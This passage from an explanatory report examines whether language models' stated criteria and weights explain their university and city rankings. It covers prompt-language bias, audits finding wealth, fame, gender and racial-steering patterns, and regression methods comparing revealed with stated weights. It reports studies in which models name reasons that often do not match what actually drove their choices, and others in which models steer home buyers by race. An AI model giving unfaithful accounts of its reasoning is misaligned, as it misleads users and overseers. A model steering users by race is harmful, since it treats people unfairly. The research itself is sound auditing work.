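| Weighted sum | | 7.4 | 9.1 | 1.7 |
| Observed score | | 7 | 10 | 3.0 |
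| Remainder | | −0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

This model scores Tsinghua 3.0 points higher in Chinese. Differences in ratings account for 1.7 of those points, differences in weights account for none, and 1.3 remain unexplained. The model's stated criteria and weights could therefore be accurate and identical in both languages despite the gap.

A list that only ranks the criteria might also not show a change in weights. Suppose the Chinese weights were 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Reputation would still come first and the other two would still tie, so the ranked lists would be identical. But the Chinese weighted sum would rise to 9.4, and 0.25 of the gap would come from weights and 1.75 from ratings, with 1.0 unexplained.

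The remainder is not a reliable measure of national bias. Part of it may come from rounding. If the model rounded its weighted sums to whole numbers, the scores in the table would be 7 and 9, which would account for 0.3 of the 1.3. The model may also use a criterion missing from the list, such as the language of teaching, or score everything more generously in Chinese. Bias can also affect the ratings. If a general preference for Tsinghua raises all its ratings in Chinese (a halo effect), the calculation will attribute the result to the ratings rather than to that preference.

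Some differences in ratings may be reasonable. The prompts didn't give the student's home country, but their language was a clue. A student who writes in Chinese can probably follow lectures in Chinese and may not need a visa to study in Beijing, so it is sensible to rate Tsinghua as more affordable or accessible for that student. The same reasoning doesn't justify a higher rating on research, because the quality of a university's research doesn't depend on who is asking.

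### What writing the reasons changed

GPT-3.5's gap for China was 0.19 when it gave only scores and 0.68 when it wrote an analysis of each university first. These figures are unstable, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the written text affected the scores. An analysis in Chinese may leave out drawbacks that an analysis in English would include, and the score may then reflect the more favourable text. The two Tsinghua replies fit this explanation. If it is right, much of the gap comes from how the model judges the university on familiar criteria, which readers can see in the analysis. In that case, the researchers were too quick to rule out differences in valuation.

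GPT-4's gap for China was almost the same without the analysis (0.54) as with it (0.52). GPT-4 favoured Chinese universities in Chinese even without writing reasons, so when it did write them, it may have given the same scores it would have given anyway. The similar averages don't prove this, since writing the analysis could have raised some scores and lowered others.

Liu and colleagues report that written reasoning increased bias in GPT-3.5 and Sonnet. For GPT-3.5, the gap did grow in all five countries where English isn't the main language. Sonnet's gap grew for Japan and slightly for China and South Korea, but it shrank for France and hardly changed for Germany. GPT-4's gap fell sharply for Japan and rose for South Korea. These results are too uneven to support a general rule that reasoning worsens or reduces local-language bias.

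A change in score when the model writes reasons is also poor evidence that the reasons are faithful, because it shows that the text as a whole had an effect but not which part did. If an analysis praises Tsinghua's laboratories and mentions its fees, the praise may affect the score while the mention of fees does not. Repeating the comparison on current models would take more care, because many of them write a chain of thought first even when the prompt doesn't request an analysis. A researcher would have to switch that off where the developer allows it.

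### Prompt language in newer models

Research from 2025 and 2026 on newer models mostly concerns countries, leaders and groups of people, and the results conflict. In *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025), Chang, Weener and colleagues had models rate world leaders on a five-point scale and found that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, rated Xi Jinping and China more favourably in Chinese than in English. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (2026) used 36,000 prompts on 60 political issues and found that both the prompt's language and the model's country of origin affected the answers. Language mattered most on issues about China, particularly sovereignty and human rights. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025), however, reports that four models seldom changed their position on a country when the researchers switched languages.

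The best evidence on a cause comes from Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*. They gave Llama 2 13B, a small open model that had seen little Chinese, extra training on Chinese text and then asked it in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions. After training on 6,400 news articles scripted by the government, it gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web pages had a similar but weaker effect. The result for ordinary web pages is relevant to universities because, although Tsinghua is not a political topic in the way China's leaders are, Chinese web pages may still describe it more favourably than English ones do. If so, a model could learn that difference without anyone having intended it.

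*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) found the reverse of local-language bias. The study gave 16 open-weight models sentences that already contained enough evidence for the right label, such as "credible" or "not credible", and changed only the name of the country, company or politician. Chinese names did slightly worse in Chinese than in English, and Russian names did slightly worse in Russian. This design leaves little room for differences in ratings, because the model doesn't have to recall anything about the country. The result would fit with the Tsinghua scores if language changes the evidence a model recalls but has little effect when the prompt supplies the evidence. This is only a hypothesis, because the models and tasks also differ, but it suggests that ratings are the likelier source of the gap.

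The language of the prompt can also change the level of the scores more than their order. In *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (Di, Yang and colleagues, 2026), six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, rated the people of 34 Chinese regions on traits such as friendliness and capability. For every model, the regions' order in Chinese and English correlated at 0.75 or more. GLM-5.2's competence ratings were lower in English by an average of 0.74 points out of five, yet its order still correlated at 0.83. The effect of language on GLM-5.2 therefore looks large in its average ratings but modest in its ranking. Because all the regions are in China, the study can't show whether China as a whole gains from prompts in Chinese.

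None of these results separates the effect of a prompt's language from the effect of what that language suggests about the user. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) separates them using personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, for users from ten countries. Some prompts stated the user's country in English and others stated it in the local language, so a difference between them should come from language alone. In the local language, Claude Sonnet 4.5's advice moved 0.14 points on a five-point scale towards family and community, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's moved 0.14 points towards individual choice. GPT-5.4 showed no clear change. Both effects are small, and neither would remain significant after a strict correction for testing three models, but they suggest that we shouldn't expect language to affect every new model in the same way.

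Changing the language of a prompt doesn't fully change a model's assumptions about where the user lives. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the legal drinking age, without naming a country. In languages other than English, the American answer appeared in 50% of replies, compared with the 26% expected from chance overlap between countries. A model asked in Chinese about universities could therefore still judge fees or visas partly from an American's position. It would then list "cost" as a criterion in both English and Chinese, but with a somewhat different meaning in each.

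Chatbots may also receive the user's location in hidden instructions. Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, put a country into a short user profile and asked questions unrelated to geography. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the country in 16% of its replies, whereas without a location the rate was at most 0.04% for all five models. Setting the location to "Unknown" raised one small model's rate from 0.04% to between 0.5% and 2.9%. Someone testing university scores should therefore omit the location field and avoid consumer apps that might add one.

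### Data that would settle the Tsinghua case

The published scores cannot be split into weights, ratings and a remainder, but a new study could collect the missing data. It would have the model score Tsinghua, Harvard and Kyoto in English and Chinese, with the student's home country given as China, given as Britain, or left out. If an English prompt that names China as the home country raises Tsinghua's score as much as a Chinese prompt does, the model is probably responding to the student's circumstances. If the Chinese prompt still adds a point or two when the home country is the same, the language itself affects the score.

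The scores for Harvard and Kyoto show whether replies in Chinese give higher scores to all universities. If Tsinghua scores 1.5 points higher in Chinese and the other two each score 0.5 points higher, the gain specific to Tsinghua is 1.0 point.

In separate conversations, the model would rate each university on each criterion in both languages, for the same student. The weights should be estimated from the model's scores or choices across many universities in each language, since the study is partly checking the weights the model reports. These ratings and weights can then replace the invented numbers in the table above.

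Swapping the analyses between languages would then show whether the gap arises while the model writes them. The researcher translates the Chinese analysis of Tsinghua into English and asks for a score in English, then does the reverse with the English analysis. If the translated Chinese analysis gets close to a 10 in English, its content accounts for the gap. If the score drops to about 7, the gap depends on the language the model scores in. Translating a few analyses into the other language and back, then scoring them again, would show whether translation itself changes the score.

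Each cell needs many replies. If scores for one university have a standard deviation of one point, 30 replies in each language give a margin of error of about half a point on the gap between languages, which is larger than most of the gaps in the study. With 100 replies in each language, the margin falls to about 0.3 points.

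## What university and city rankings by models follow in practice

The language of a prompt influences a model's scores in a way that a list of criteria would not reveal. Audits, in which researchers ask a model for many choices and look for patterns in the answers, have found three other such influences: the wealth of a place, the fame of a university and the identity of the user. Most of these audits did not collect the model's reasons, so they cannot show that it misreported them, but they do show which patterns a truthful list of criteria would have to explain.

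As with published university rankings, an ordinary criterion that correlates with wealth or fame could explain some of the patterns. For example, a model that scored cities only on their hospitals would still favour rich cities.

### Forced choices between places

*The silicon gaze* (Kerche, Zook and Graham, 2026), the largest audit, put 20.3 million queries to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, between March and May 2025. A typical query was "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" The prompt instructed the model to pick one and reply with only its name. The 311 question templates covered subjects from safety and business to bread and the beauty of residents, and the places compared were countries, states, cities and neighbourhoods. About 4.5 million queries compared cities, 91 of which were American and 79 British.

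The model compared each pair twice, with the order of the names reversed the second time. This was necessary because, in early tests, the model always chose the first-named country on some questions. A place gained a point if the model chose it both times, lost a point if the model rejected it both times, and got no points if the two answers differed. Each American city was compared with 90 others, so its score could range from −90 to 90.

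None of the article's maps and charts compares one city with another. The full rankings are on a public website where people can search for their own city, according to the University of Oxford's *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026). The published results closest to a choice of where to live are for neighbourhoods and states. In London, New York and Rio de Janeiro, the model tended to pick neighbourhoods with more white or affluent residents as having more beautiful people. Among American states, it ranked the Pacific coast and New England highest for happiness and the Deep South lowest.

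Reasonable criteria might explain the happiness ranking. Kerche and colleagues observe that it resembles rankings by life expectancy, income and outdoor recreation, and an adviser might reasonably use all three to guess where people are happy. If a model listed health, income and leisure as its criteria, that list would account for the pattern. No comparable criterion exists for beauty. A list that accounted for the beauty ranking would probably have to include the wealth or race of the residents, and a chatbot seems very unlikely to give either as a reason.

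The forced-choice answers also left out the criteria that a user would normally see. When the researchers asked ChatGPT an open question, "What is the best country in the world?", it listed several criteria and named high-income, mostly Western countries under them. The audit can't show whether ChatGPT used the same criteria for its one-word answers.

A weighted sum gives each place a fixed score, so a model whose choices fit one must prefer A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C. The researchers found that this rule did not hold for GPT-4o or any other model they tested, so they compared every pair, but they don't report how often it failed. Failures could come from near-ties and the order of the names. They could also come from a model using different criteria for different pairs, such as beaches for two coastal cities and museums for two capitals. No single list of weights would describe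 all the choices of a model that did this.

### Five proposed biases

Kerche and colleagues sort the patterns they saw into five biases.

| Bias | Proposed mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | The model learns most from text that is easy to collect, much of it in English and from rich countries | France comes first for bread, while sub-Saharan Africa ranks low despite its own baking traditions |
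| Pattern | The model repeats word pairings that are common in its training text | Rich countries rank high for "smarter" people, and Chad comes last |
| Averaging | The model reduces many varied sources to one broad impression | Iran comes first for poetry, probably because of the fame of Rumi and Hafez |
| Trope | The model repeats familiar stereotypes | Costa Rica comes first for "vibes", which matches its slogan "pura vida" |
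| Proxy | The model replaces a vague quality with something countable | The United States and Israel rank high for entrepreneurial spirit, perhaps because of their start-up funding |

The evidence for the rankings is fairly solid for this one model. Repeating a question produced the same answer 97% of the time, and on the one question used to compare models, GPT-4o-mini and the larger GPT-4o differed in 3% of choices. The evidence for the explanations is much weaker. The article does not compare a country's rank with the amount of text about it, which would test for availability bias, or count how often "smart" appears near its name, which would test for pattern bias. It describes its discussion as interpretive and leaves statistical comparisons to later papers. The university's summary that ChatGPT "systematically favours wealthier, Western regions" fits the maps, but the article does not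 calculate a correlation with income.

The five biases also overlap, as the paper acknowledges. Iran's first place for poetry could come from a stereotype as easily as from averaging, or it could be a defensible answer. It is therefore better to treat the five biases as hypotheses about what produced a ranking.

Proxy bias can lead readers to misunderstand even an accurate list of criteria. A model might correctly list "entrepreneurial spirit" as a criterion while its ratings on that criterion follow venture capital. A founder who doesn't need investors would then get poor advice from a ranking whose stated criterion sounded right.

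### Wealth in ratings of places

An older study, *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* (Manvi, Khanna and colleagues, 2024), includes the kind of measurement that *The silicon gaze* lacks. The researchers gave five models the coordinates, address and surroundings of places across the world and asked for ratings from 0.0 to 9.9. The models did well on factual subjects. For instance, GPT-4 Turbo's ratings of infant mortality had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the real rates.

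The researchers then asked the models to rate the residents' likability, attractiveness, morality, intelligence and work ethic. These ratings tended to rise with infant survival, which the researchers used as a stand-in for economic conditions. For morality, the correlation was 0.63 for Google's Gemini Pro, 0.55 for Mixtral 8x7B and 0.10 for GPT-4 Turbo. Infant survival predicted the ratings better than population density, built-up land or lights at night did.

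A correlation ignores how far apart the ratings are, so the study also defines a bias score:

$$B = \rho \times \mathrm{MAD} \times a^2$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation with infant survival, MAD is the average distance of the ratings from their mean, and $a$ is the share of questions the model answered. With a correlation of 0.6 and an average distance of one point, a model that always answers scores 0.6, while one that answers half the time scores 0.15. A low score can come from weak correlation, nearly equal ratings or frequent refusals. Averaged over the five traits, Gemini Pro scored 0.54, GPT-4 Turbo 0.10 and Llama 2 70B 0.09.

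GPT-4 Turbo's correlation for morality rose from 0.10 to 0.55 when the researchers used the probabilities it assigned to different ratings instead of the rating it printed. The probabilities showed small but consistent differences between places that did not appear in the printed ratings.

These models are now old, and the questions were about residents rather than places to live. A family choosing a city can reasonably consider infant survival and the clean water and hospitals that go with it, so a relocation score that rose with infant survival would need no special explanation. The morality ratings do need one, because a place's wealth doesn't make its people more or less moral. If a relocation rationale includes praise for a city's "friendly people", though, the findings on likability are a reason to check whether that praise correlates with income.

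### Cities that win on any question

The best published example of direct comparisons between cities is a piece of journalism, *Never tell an AI you're from Naples*, written for the campaign and research group AlgorithmWatch. Kayser-Bril (2026) used the same method of paired questions and points to ask four open-weight models which European cities have more intelligent people. The models were Google's Gemma 3, a model from the French company Mistral, and the publicly funded Lucie (French) and PLLuM (Polish). All four put Stockholm and Vienna at or near the top, and Sofia, Marseille and Naples near the bottom. Correlations between the models' rankings ranged from 0.47 to 0.77.

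The models did not favour their own countries. The Polish model PLLuM gave Warsaw no advantage, and neither French model favoured Paris or Marseille. Local-language bias is a separate question.

Kayser-Bril then asked the models for the "most stupid" cities. Consistent answers would reverse the intelligence ranking, but only Gemma 3's two rankings were negatively correlated. Lucie and PLLuM seemed to put Vienna or Stockholm first on almost any question. All four models also ranked cities by an invented adjective, "applestogliggogistest".

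Lucie's and PLLuM's choices hardly depended on the criterion in the question, which looks like a strong halo effect. With such an effect, a model's ranking would almost never contradict its stated criteria. If a model rates Stockholm above Naples on every criterion, Stockholm ranks higher under any set of positive weights, so the model could cite jobs, safety or climate and the ranking would be consistent with any of them. Wealth or fame might explain the general preference, but the test can't separate them.

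The contrast with Manvi and colleagues suggests that the question format contributes. They included subjects that should barely vary by place, such as residents' body temperature, and found little agreement between their five models. Their prompts asked for one rating at a time, whereas a paired question makes the model pick a winner even if the adjective is meaningless. A city audit could include a reversed question and a nonsense one, and let the model answer "neither". If a city still wins on both, its wins on jobs or safety are less trustworthy.

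### Fame and the applicant's background

*Where Should I Study?*, the main audit of university advice, tested three small open models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each, on 360 simulated applicants. The applicants covered every combination of 40 nationalities, three genders (male, female and transgender) and three levels of financial background. Each was a final-year undergraduate who wanted three master's programmes "where I have a good chance of acceptance". Each model answered every applicant ten times, and together they produced more than 25,000 recommendations. Depending on the model, between 52% and 80% of the recommendations were for universities in the United States or Britain, which have 19% of the universities in the study's QS list.

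In a simpler version, the prompt gave only one fact about the applicant. The table shows which university each model then recommended most often.

| Only fact given | Gemma 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low financial background | Boston University | Edinburgh | Texas at Austin |
| Moderate financial background | Chicago | Edinburgh | UCLA |
| High financial background | Oxford | Oxford | Stanford |
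| Male | Boston University | Cambridge | MIT |
| Female | Boston University | Edinburgh | MIT |
| Transgender | UC Berkeley | Edinburgh | Michigan |
| Chinese | Oxford | Edinburgh | MIT |
| Indian | Oxford | Edinburgh | Illinois |
| Nigerian | Oxford | Edinburgh | Manchester |
| Cuban | Oxford | Edinburgh | UC Berkeley |

Every university in the table is in the United States or Britain. Nationality did not change Llama's or Gemma's most frequent choice for these four groups, although visas, fees and distance differ greatly between a Nigerian and a Chinese applicant. If either model had listed "cost and visas" among its criteria, its most frequent choice would not have reflected them. Academic reputation would explain most of the table, and the larger models in Liu and colleagues' study listed it among their criteria. But reputation seems to have outweighed the user's only stated criterion,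 a good chance of acceptance, since Oxford, MIT and Stanford reject most applicants.

Financial background had a clearer effect. The researchers converted each university's QS rank into a reputation score, with 1 for the top university and 0 for those ranked below 1,200th or not at all. From high to low financial background, the average score of recommended universities fell from 0.96 to 0.57 for Mistral, from 0.90 to 0.79 for Llama, and from 0.65 to 0.55 for Gemma. Mistral's drop is equivalent to moving from about 44th place to about 514th, but the 0.57 average could equally result from recommending near-top universities 59% of the time and unranked ones the rest of the time.

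Affordability could be a legitimate reason for some of this loss of prestige, since an applicant with little money may need low fees. The researchers object that many institutions offer scholarships and describe the pattern as "digital gatekeeping". The study did not record what the recommended programmes cost, so its data fit both readings. Affordability would be a fair explanation if the less famous universities were also cheaper, but if they were not, the model was treating poorer applicants as weaker ones.

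The effect of gender is harder to defend. When the prompt gave only the applicant's gender, Llama's most frequent programme was computer science for men, data science for women and gender studies for transgender applicants. Mistral's was computer science for both men and women and social work for transgender applicants. When another version of the prompt described a strong academic record and gave the applicant's field of study, women and transgender applicants with a background in engineering still got many suggestions in social policy. Safety or local laws might justify recommending a different city to a transgender applicant, but not a different subject. A list of criteria could account for this pattern only if it included assumptions about what people of each gender want to study.

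The researchers also asked the models for universities "regionally accessible from my location". The average reputation score dropped from 0.85 to 0.54 for Llama and from 0.59 to 0.30 for Gemma, so the preference for famous names changed with the prompt. The study's distance scores are too doubtful to show whether the new suggestions were closer. Under the published formula, a high-income applicant's score could not fall below about 0.135, even for a university on the other side of the Earth, yet the study reports an average of 0.125 for Gemma.

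Its counts by country also need caution. Gemma and Mistral apparently recommended none of the 46 Indian universities in the QS list, and Llama recommended one. India's overall score remained at zero for all three models even after applicants asked for nearby options. Some of these low results may come from a failure to match names, for example if a model wrote "IIT Bombay" and the list had the full title. Unmatched names would also lower the reputation scores. The table of most frequent choices is less affected.

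Fame can also affect which universities a model mentions. Ranjan and Gupta (2024), in *Evaluation of LLMs Biases Towards Elite Universities*, had GPT-3.5, Gemini and Claude 3 Sonnet invent 432 profiles of staff at Google, Meta and Microsoft. Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Harvard appeared 72 times per 100 profiles, compared with 9 times per 100 staff on LinkedIn. A profile with a Stanford bachelor's degree and an MIT doctorate counts twice in these figures. GPT-3.5's figure was 117 per 100, while Gemini's was 28. The profiles were not recommendations, but they suggest that criteria can't fully explain a model's choices, because a criterion such as low cost can't help a good university that the model never mentions. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by listing the universities in the prompt. Hiding the universities' names would also remove fame from the comparison itself.

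### Relocation advice and the user's race

In *Unequal Opportunities*, Dudy, Tholeti and colleagues (2025) gave models open-ended requests to recommend American cities and towns for relocation, tourism and starting a business. They found consistent demographic biases in the responses and warned of a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which recommendations bring more people and money to places that already have plenty.

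The *Supplementary material for Unequal Opportunities* (2025) covers six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Some prompts came from Reddit posts. In one, a family moving to Michigan wanted water within walking or cycling distance, fewer than 30,000 residents, cheap rent, little crime and no prison nearby. Other prompts named only the state. The researchers compared the recommended places on census measures such as income, rent, unemployment and race.

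For the vague prompts, jobs and public services could explain a preference for richer places. Rent can help check this, because affordability should favour poorer ones. If affordability is a model's main stated reason but the model keeps recommending towns with high rents, either something else on its list outweighs affordability or the list is incomplete. The check is stricter for the Michigan family, who asked for cheap rent.

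Dudy and colleagues collected the models' reasons and measured how similar those reasons were across replies, comparing the 15 most distinctive words in each and the overall meaning. This comparison can reveal stock phrases, such as a "vibrant downtown" in every reply, but it can't show whether the reasons explain the choice of towns.

American fair housing law forbids steering, which means guiding home buyers towards or away from areas because of their race or another protected characteristic. *Racial Steering by Large Language Models* (2024) found that GPT-4 directed Black and White users to neighbourhoods where their own race was the majority. When users did not state their race, the model's recommendations most resembled those for White users.

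Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, extended the test to seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek V3. The researchers work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, which campaigns against housing discrimination. They asked each model for five zip codes in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles or New York for a buyer who was Black, Hispanic, White or of unstated race. One prompt gave no preferences, a second added one of four sets of preferences, and a third also told the model to infer the buyer's priorities first. They ran each combination 20 times, which produced 2,880 replies per model.

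To measure steering, the researchers correlated how often a model recommended each zip code with the share of its residents who were of the buyer's race. When buyers stated no preferences, at least one of the seven models steered Black, White or Hispanic buyers towards areas of their own race in 11 of the 12 combinations of race and city. The exception was Hispanic buyers in Houston. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would flag at least one model in about 30% of combinations, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. This doesn't mean that most models steered, since generally only one did for Black buyers in the three cities other than Los Angeles.

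Adding preferences usually increased the number of models that steered buyers. In Chicago, GPT-4o and Claude directed Black buyers with family-related preferences to mostly Black zip codes on the South Side, many of which scored poorly on an index of income, employment and housing. With the same preferences, Hispanic buyers, White buyers and buyers of unstated race mostly got zip codes on the North Side. In Houston, however, adding preferences removed or reversed the steering of Black buyers.

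This design rules out many innocent explanations that the audits of places leave open. Schools, parks and crime in a zip code are the same whoever asks, and the buyers' stated preferences were the same too. The North Side's wealth could explain why a model recommends it, but not why the model recommends it to one buyer and not to another. To account for that difference, a list of criteria would have to include something that depends on the buyer's race. "A community where you will feel at home" might qualify, and some buyers do want that, but these buyers hadn't asked for neighbours of their own race.

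A model might also have assumed that Black buyers had less money, in which case the hidden criterion would be affordability. This would fit the finding that there was usually no steering outside Houston when the preferences included a tight budget and a limit on commuting. A stated budget may make a model less likely to guess a buyer's means from race, though the commuting limit could also have prevented steering by narrowing the choice of areas.

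Samad and colleagues collected the key terms that models used to justify their recommendations but left the analysis for later work. In the third version of the prompt, they also recorded two to four priorities that the model inferred for each buyer, in order of importance. Those records could help explain the Chicago results. If the model inferred different priorities for Black and White families who had asked for the same things, its stated reasons would show the influence of race. If it inferred the same priorities but still recommended opposite ends of the city, those priorities could not explain the difference.

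## Estimating weights from choices and comparing them with stated weights

In audits of real universities and cities, it is hard to separate the effects of criteria that tend to go together. A researcher who invents the options can vary each criterion separately, collect hundreds of the model's choices and estimate how much each criterion affected them. The researcher can then compare these estimates, called revealed weights, with the model's stated weights. The published tests cover other decisions, such as choosing a drug, software or a condo. The same method should work for universities and cities, though the percentages may differ.

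### From choices to revealed weights

Suppose a researcher takes four criteria that models name when asked openly (reputation, careers, affordability and diversity) and lets each be low, medium or high. This gives 81 possible university profiles and 3,240 pairs of them. In 2,025 pairs, each university beats the other on at least one criterion. In the other pairs, one university is at least as good on every criterion, so choosing it reveals little about the weights.

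Freedman and Toni fit formulas to models' choices between pairs of profiles. They kept only pairs with a trade-off and showed each pair in four versions, using two orders of the criteria and swapping which profile was option A.

Plain labels such as "Option A" are safer than invented names. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had models choose between fictional city names with no other information. The models tended to prefer shorter names and names that began with a vowel. The order of the options also affected choices, but not always in the same direction. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first of two baby names 82% of the time, while GPT-5 Mini chose the first of two cities 39% of the time.

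The model should see each pair in a new conversation and reply only with A or B. Asking several times helps, because a model that picks A in two replies out of three has a weaker preference than one that always picks it. The researcher then fits a logistic regression, which finds the coefficients that best reproduce the choices:

$$\ln\frac{P_A}{1-P_A} = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{m} \beta_j \, d_j$$

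Here $P_A$ is the probability that the model picks option A, $d_j$ is A's level on criterion $j$ minus B's, and the coefficient $\beta_j$ is the criterion's revealed weight. Low, medium and high are coded as −1, 0 and 1, so each difference lies between −2 and 2. The constant $\beta_0$ accounts for any tendency to pick the first option. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, so a coefficient of 1.2 means that one extra level multiplies the odds of picking A by about 3.3.

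A regression returns coefficients even for a model that answers at random, so the estimated weights have to be tested on choices left out of the regression. These should involve new pairs, because a reordered version of a pair already used is too easy to predict. The weights' accuracy should also be compared with that of a simple rule, such as picking whichever option is better on more criteria.

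Repeating some pairs shows how consistent the choices are, and so how well a formula could predict them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked more than 400 people over several sessions which of two patients should receive a kidney. On average, people changed their answer to the same case about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the trade-off was hard. If a language model changes its answers that often, no formula can predict every choice.

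The stated weights, like lists of criteria, should come from a fresh conversation. Gu, Wang and Han warn in *Alignment Revisited* that a model often adjusts its answers to match a preference it stated earlier in the same chat. The researcher asks the model to divide 100 points among the criteria in several fresh conversations, averages the answers, and compares the averages with the coefficients.

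### A worked choice between two universities

All the numbers in this table are invented. The third column is university A's level minus university B's, and the fourth is that difference times the coefficient.

| | Coefficient | A minus B | Contribution | Share of revealed weight | Stated weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 46% | 35% |
| Careers | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 31% | 20% |
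| Affordability | 0.5 | −2 | −1.0 | 19% | 15% |
| Diversity | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 4% | 30% |
| Total | 2.6 | | 0.4 | 100% | 100% |

The contributions add up to 0.4. If the model has no bias toward the first option, it chooses A with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.4})$, or about 60%. Reputation is the driver of that choice because it contributes most in A's favour.

Suppose the model picks A and names diversity as its main reason. The reason is plausible, since A is far more diverse than B, but diversity contributed only a sixth as much to the choice as reputation did. The model would still pick A 55% of the time if the two universities were equally diverse, but only 31% of the time if they had equal reputations.

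In the other 40% of replies, the model picks B, and the driver is affordability, the only criterion on which B is better. Careers has the second-largest coefficient but has no effect here because the two universities score the same on it. A reply could therefore accurately describe careers as very important in general and still leave them out of the reasons for this choice. A researcher has to decide whether to test the claim about general importance or the claim about this choice.

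The last two columns compare the stated and estimated weights as a whole. The two sets differ by 13 points on average, mostly because the model's stated weight for diversity is much higher than the weight estimated from its choices. Their correlation is 0.27, but a correlation based on four pairs of weights is very unstable. Studies that use correlations combine many decisions, and a study with only one set of criteria should report the gaps instead.

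The coefficients are also uncertain. With about 400 choices, each would have a standard error of roughly 0.1, which is as large as diversity's coefficient. The researcher could conclude that diversity mattered much less than reputation, but not that it mattered at all. Halving the standard error would take four times as many choices.

### Correlated criteria and the range of values

This method works less well on real universities because reputation and careers tend to be correlated. If any two universities always differed by the same amount on both, coefficients of 1.2 and 0.8 would predict exactly the same choices as 2.0 and 0, and the regression could not distinguish between them. A correlation of 0.9 between the two differences makes each coefficient about 2.3 times as uncertain as it would be with no correlation, so the researcher needs about five times as many choices to get the same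 precision. Blumer and colleagues had this problem with features of names, such as overall popularity and popularity in a particular decade, and caution that a regression may shift weight from one feature to another that is closely correlated with it.

A real name also brings in facts that are missing from the profile. A model choosing between Harvard and Kyoto may respond to wealth, fame or language, and the regression will attribute some of that response to whichever listed criterion correlates with it most. Invented profiles avoid this problem, but they include odd combinations, such as an excellent reputation with terrible job prospects, which a model might treat differently from ordinary ones. Changing one fact at a time in a realistic description is therefore a useful second test.

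Even when the criteria are independent, a weight depends on the range of values in the profiles. Suppose each extra £1,000 in annual fees lowers the log-odds of a choice by 0.05. Between the cheapest and most expensive universities, the log-odds then change by 0.2 in a study where fees run from £8,000 to £12,000, and by 2.0 in a study where they run from zero to £40,000. Researchers often divide each difference by its range before fitting, which would make the coefficient for cost 0.2 in the first study and 2.0 in the second. Readers might conclude that cost barely affects the model's choices or that little else does, although the model responds to fees in the same way in both studies.

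Stated weights also depend on the range of amounts being compared. A 30% weight on cost could be right when the universities range from free to very expensive, but wrong when they cost about the same. Labels such as "low" and "high" don't specify the amounts, so it is better to put real amounts in the profiles and to give their range when asking for stated weights.

### How often the named reason matches the driver

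Freedman and Toni fitted their formula to 400 pairs of options and tested it on another 100. The decisions concerned drugs, public policies and software, and each option had four attributes, which for drugs were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The researchers tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each in a version that reasons at length and one that reasons little or not at all. Each model had to give its choice and then name the most important attribute.

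The formula predicted 80.4% of the unseen choices, compared with 69.2% for adding up the attributes with equal weights and 63.4% for counting the attributes in each option's favour. The choices were therefore fairly systematic. However, the attribute that a model named matched the driver only 61.0% of the time.

Agreement ranged from 37% for GPT-5-nano on software, with little reasoning, to 85% for GPT-5-mini on policy, with more reasoning. The reasoning versions of both GPT-5 models and Qwen had higher agreement on all three subjects, while the reasoning version of Ministral had lower agreement on all three. Asking for the reason separately made almost no difference overall. When asked in a fresh conversation to rate how decisive each attribute was, the models rated the driver highest 61.3% of the time.

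The mismatch doesn't seem to come from the formula. A version that gave each combination of differences its own probability, instead of assuming a weighted sum, predicted 80.6% of choices and matched 60.5% of the stated attributes. The models also didn't name attributes at random. When the researchers replaced a drug's durability with the symmetry of its packaging or the thickness of its label's border, the models named the irrelevant attribute in at most 0.3% of replies.

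The 61.0% is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, it is based on the driver of the choice that the formula predicted. In the fifth of cases where the model chose the other option, a reason in favour of its actual choice could not match, so the figure is too low. Second, some matches were easy. If the researchers sampled the levels evenly, about a quarter of their pairs had only one attribute in favour of each option, and picking at random among the attributes that favoured the chosen option would identify that choice's driver at least 59% of the time.

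A more informative comparison uses the actual choice and accounts for the driver's lead over the next attribute. The stated attribute differed from the driver in 42.0% of cases in the quarter with the smallest lead and 11.0% in the quarter with the largest. When the lead is small, for example if reputation contributed 1.2 and careers 1.1, naming careers would be a small error, and the regression might even have the order wrong. The mismatches in the largest-lead quarter are more worrying, because another attribute clearly contributed more to the chosen option than the stated one did.

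When the attribute a model states differs from the driver identified by the formula, removal tests support the formula's result in most cases. Freedman and Toni found 314 such cases across three combinations of model and subject, and removed each attribute in turn. Removing the driver changed the model's choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the stated attribute. When they instead set the attribute to "medium" for both options, the figures were 59.6% and 30.6%.

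Some of these changes would have happened anyway. In the main study, two replies to versions of the same pair disagreed about 27% of the time, although only the order and the random sampling had changed. The stated attributes in the disputed cases may therefore have had little effect on the choices. This comparison is rough because the 27% covers more models and subjects than the removal tests do.

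### Weights that researchers put there

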